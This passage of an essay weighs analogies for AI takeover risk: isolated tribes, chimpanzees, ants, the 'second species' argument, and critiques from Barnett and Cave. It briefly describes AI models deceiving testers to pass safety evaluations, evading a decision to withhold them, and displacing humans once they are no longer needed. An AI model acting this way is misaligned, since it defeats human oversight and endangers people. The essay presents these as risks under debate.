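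That safeguard works only if the tests are reliable and the developer can withhold a model that fails them. Deception is an especially worrying fault because a model that deceives its testers well enough will pass. And a superintelligence may be able to get around a decision to withhold it.

Being the maker of AI also has a disadvantage for humans. Soares worries that a superintelligence would have reason to fear them because they could build a second one. India needn't fear that the Sentinelese will build a rival power.

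### Living in the same places

India can protect the Sentinelese by keeping boats away from one island. No patrol could keep an AI away from humans, because data centres are near cities and use the same power stations and cables as people do.

This arrangement protects humans only while an AI needs them to run the equipment. The Sentinelese have never had that protection, because India doesn't depend on them for anything. Once an AI no longer needs people, living close to it becomes dangerous for them, because they would be using electricity and land that the AI could use itself and would be near enough to interfere with it. Their position would then be more like that of the Shompen, whose island is getting a port, than that of the Sentinelese.

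In one respect, though, contact is less dangerous for humans than for tribes, because talking to an AI can't give anyone measles or any other infection. Humans therefore have much less to gain from a no-contact policy, although an AI might make a disease on purpose.

### Chimpanzees and ants

Some writers prefer to compare humans with animals, because the gap there is in the ability to think, not just in technology. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has used chimpanzees to argue both sides of whether a superintelligent AI would threaten humans. In an April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, he proposed an AI that would try to understand the universe, and said it would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are "an interesting part of the universe", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. The newsletter botified quotes him as adding that humanity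 could hunt down all the chimpanzees but doesn't, because "we're actually glad that they exist" and want to protect their habitat.

In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk described the same animals as a warning. He said humans became much cleverer than the other primates and pushed them into a "very small habitat", leaving very few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees. He called this "one possible outcome for us".

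Musk isn't really contradicting himself, because people can be glad that chimpanzees exist and still take their forest. An AI that treated humans the same way would spare the species but take most of what people have. The hopeful version also depends on the AI being glad that humans exist, and curiosity alone didn't make Portman a safe visitor to the Sentinelese.

When someone suggests that a powerful AI would trade with humans, the stock reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, thinks this is because humans can't communicate with ants, not because ants are weak or useless.

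Ants could do useful work if people could hire them, such as clearing pipes or chasing other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3, and allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. That $5 would pay a human cleaner at $35 an hour for less than nine minutes. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

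Even a simple message would help both sides. If people could tell ants to leave the kitchen or die, many ants would live and people would save themselves some trouble. An AI could give humans that kind of warning. Grace adds that the two sides wouldn't need to share all their concepts. They could agree that one of them will move, for example, without agreeing about physics. This is a good answer to the view that Conitzer's ants rule out every sort of bargain.

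However, people could not move out of the way of an AI that heated the whole planet. Grace also concedes that ants can do many things that humans can't, while a sufficiently advanced AI could probably do everything that humans can. Humans would then be easier to talk to than ants are, but less useful. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is powerful but still can't do some things that humans can.

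### A second species

The shortest of these comparisons is what Carlsmith calls the "second species" argument. Its one premise is that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith says the argument is very far from airtight, and he uses it mainly when he has time for only a couple of sentences. He also points out that humans get to build AIs, unlike aliens on their way to Earth.

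The comparison assumes less than the others because it doesn't require the AI to want land, as colonists did, or to find humans as uninteresting as ants. But it leaves out how the first species would come to harm, and the historical cases show that this matters a great deal because it determines what protection a people needs. Guards on the road can protect a people from loggers, but if the threat is friendly visitors, they need vaccines and nurses.

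Carlsmith also warns against the opposite mistake of treating an AI as a human in disguise. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, filming and petting them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. A man who helped clean up afterwards thought Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks AIs would instead be wearing human costumes, because developers train them to seem human and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

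This weakens the hope that AI systems pick up kindness from human writing, although they do talk as though they had. In Bartha's terms, talking like a human is a similarity, but its connection with treating humans well is unclear when training rewards the talk directly. Carlsmith thinks that some AIs may deserve care, and that Treadwell was right to see bears as fellow creatures. He doesn't conclude that people should see AIs only as enemies.

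### Barnett's objection to choosing a favourite animal

Matthew Barnett, who argued with Kokotajlo about the conquistadors, objects to most analogies for AI risk. He thinks they give listeners a detailed picture of how AIs will behave without a tested model to support it, and that people choose them to suit their conclusions. For example, Ajeya Cotra once repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear off your face when grown. Barnett asks why the comparison shouldn't be with a golden retriever instead.

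Like AI, retrievers have been shaped by humans, who bred them for friendliness over many generations. But people are still much more powerful than their dogs. An adult chimpanzee is stronger than the person who raised it, but nobody bred it to be gentle. A superintelligence would differ from any animal because it would be shaped by humans, as retrievers were, and also have a greater advantage in power over them than a chimpanzee has.

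Barnett would mostly replace analogies with direct arguments about AI. He expects AIs to develop within human society, trained on human data and constantly inspected, which would make them quite unlike an alien species. He accepts that an analogy can explain an idea or show that something is possible, but says people who want to estimate how likely it is should collect all the relevant cases, including those that don't support their view. Walker and colleagues' search for every documented epidemic in the Amazon comes much closer to that standard than a table of eight encounters.

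One reader replied that Barnett can't avoid analogies either. Barnett describes his expectations as an extension of current trends, which treats future AI as similar to present AI. That comparison may be the best one available for the next few years, but it gets less reliable as AIs become able to manage without people, because no present system can do that.

A better reply, which I think most defenders would accept, is that analogies help us find causes to look for directly in AI. The roads in the Amazon are a reason to ask what would make it easier for an AI to do harm, and the war in Tasmania is a reason to ask whether an AI's expansion would turn humans into a threat to it. We can't tell from either case how likely that is, but both make the possibility harder to overlook.

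### Cave's history of intelligence

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) asks why people expect clever machines to rule them. Aristotle held that those who possess reason should rule and that those who lack it are slaves by nature. Europeans revived this idea to justify their empires, claiming that the peoples they conquered were too unintelligent to govern themselves. Cave cites the historian Michael Adas on how Victorians such as the clergyman Frederic Farrar used the supposed backwardness of whole peoples to excuse their destruction. Farrar's examples included the Tasmanians, who had in fact survived.

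Cave suggests that people who grew up with this ideology will naturally fear that a more intelligent machine would enslave them. In an earlier essay, *Intelligence*, he wrote that anyone who believes the top positions belong to the most intelligent should expect robots to take them. He thinks the ideology also helps to explain why affluent white men have been the loudest voices warning about superintelligence. Their privileges have long rested on a claim to superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose if something more intelligent comes along.

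Cave's history is a good reason to be careful with the tribe analogy. Putting humans in the place of a tribe can suggest that tribes are to states as ants are to people, a false idea that has done great harm. Cave's history also shows one way *V* can fall, since colonists who ranked other peoples as inferior found it easier to take their land. Human writing contains a great deal of this reasoning, and nobody knows whether training an AI on it would affect how the AI treated people.

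But the origin of a fear doesn't tell us whether it is justified. Someone may worry about superintelligence for bad reasons and still be right. The case for worrying requires only an actor with enough power to take what it wants, not a belief that the intelligent deserve to rule. Many uncontacted peoples hide from outsiders or shoot at them because they or their grandparents met people with guns, not because of Aristotle's ideas.
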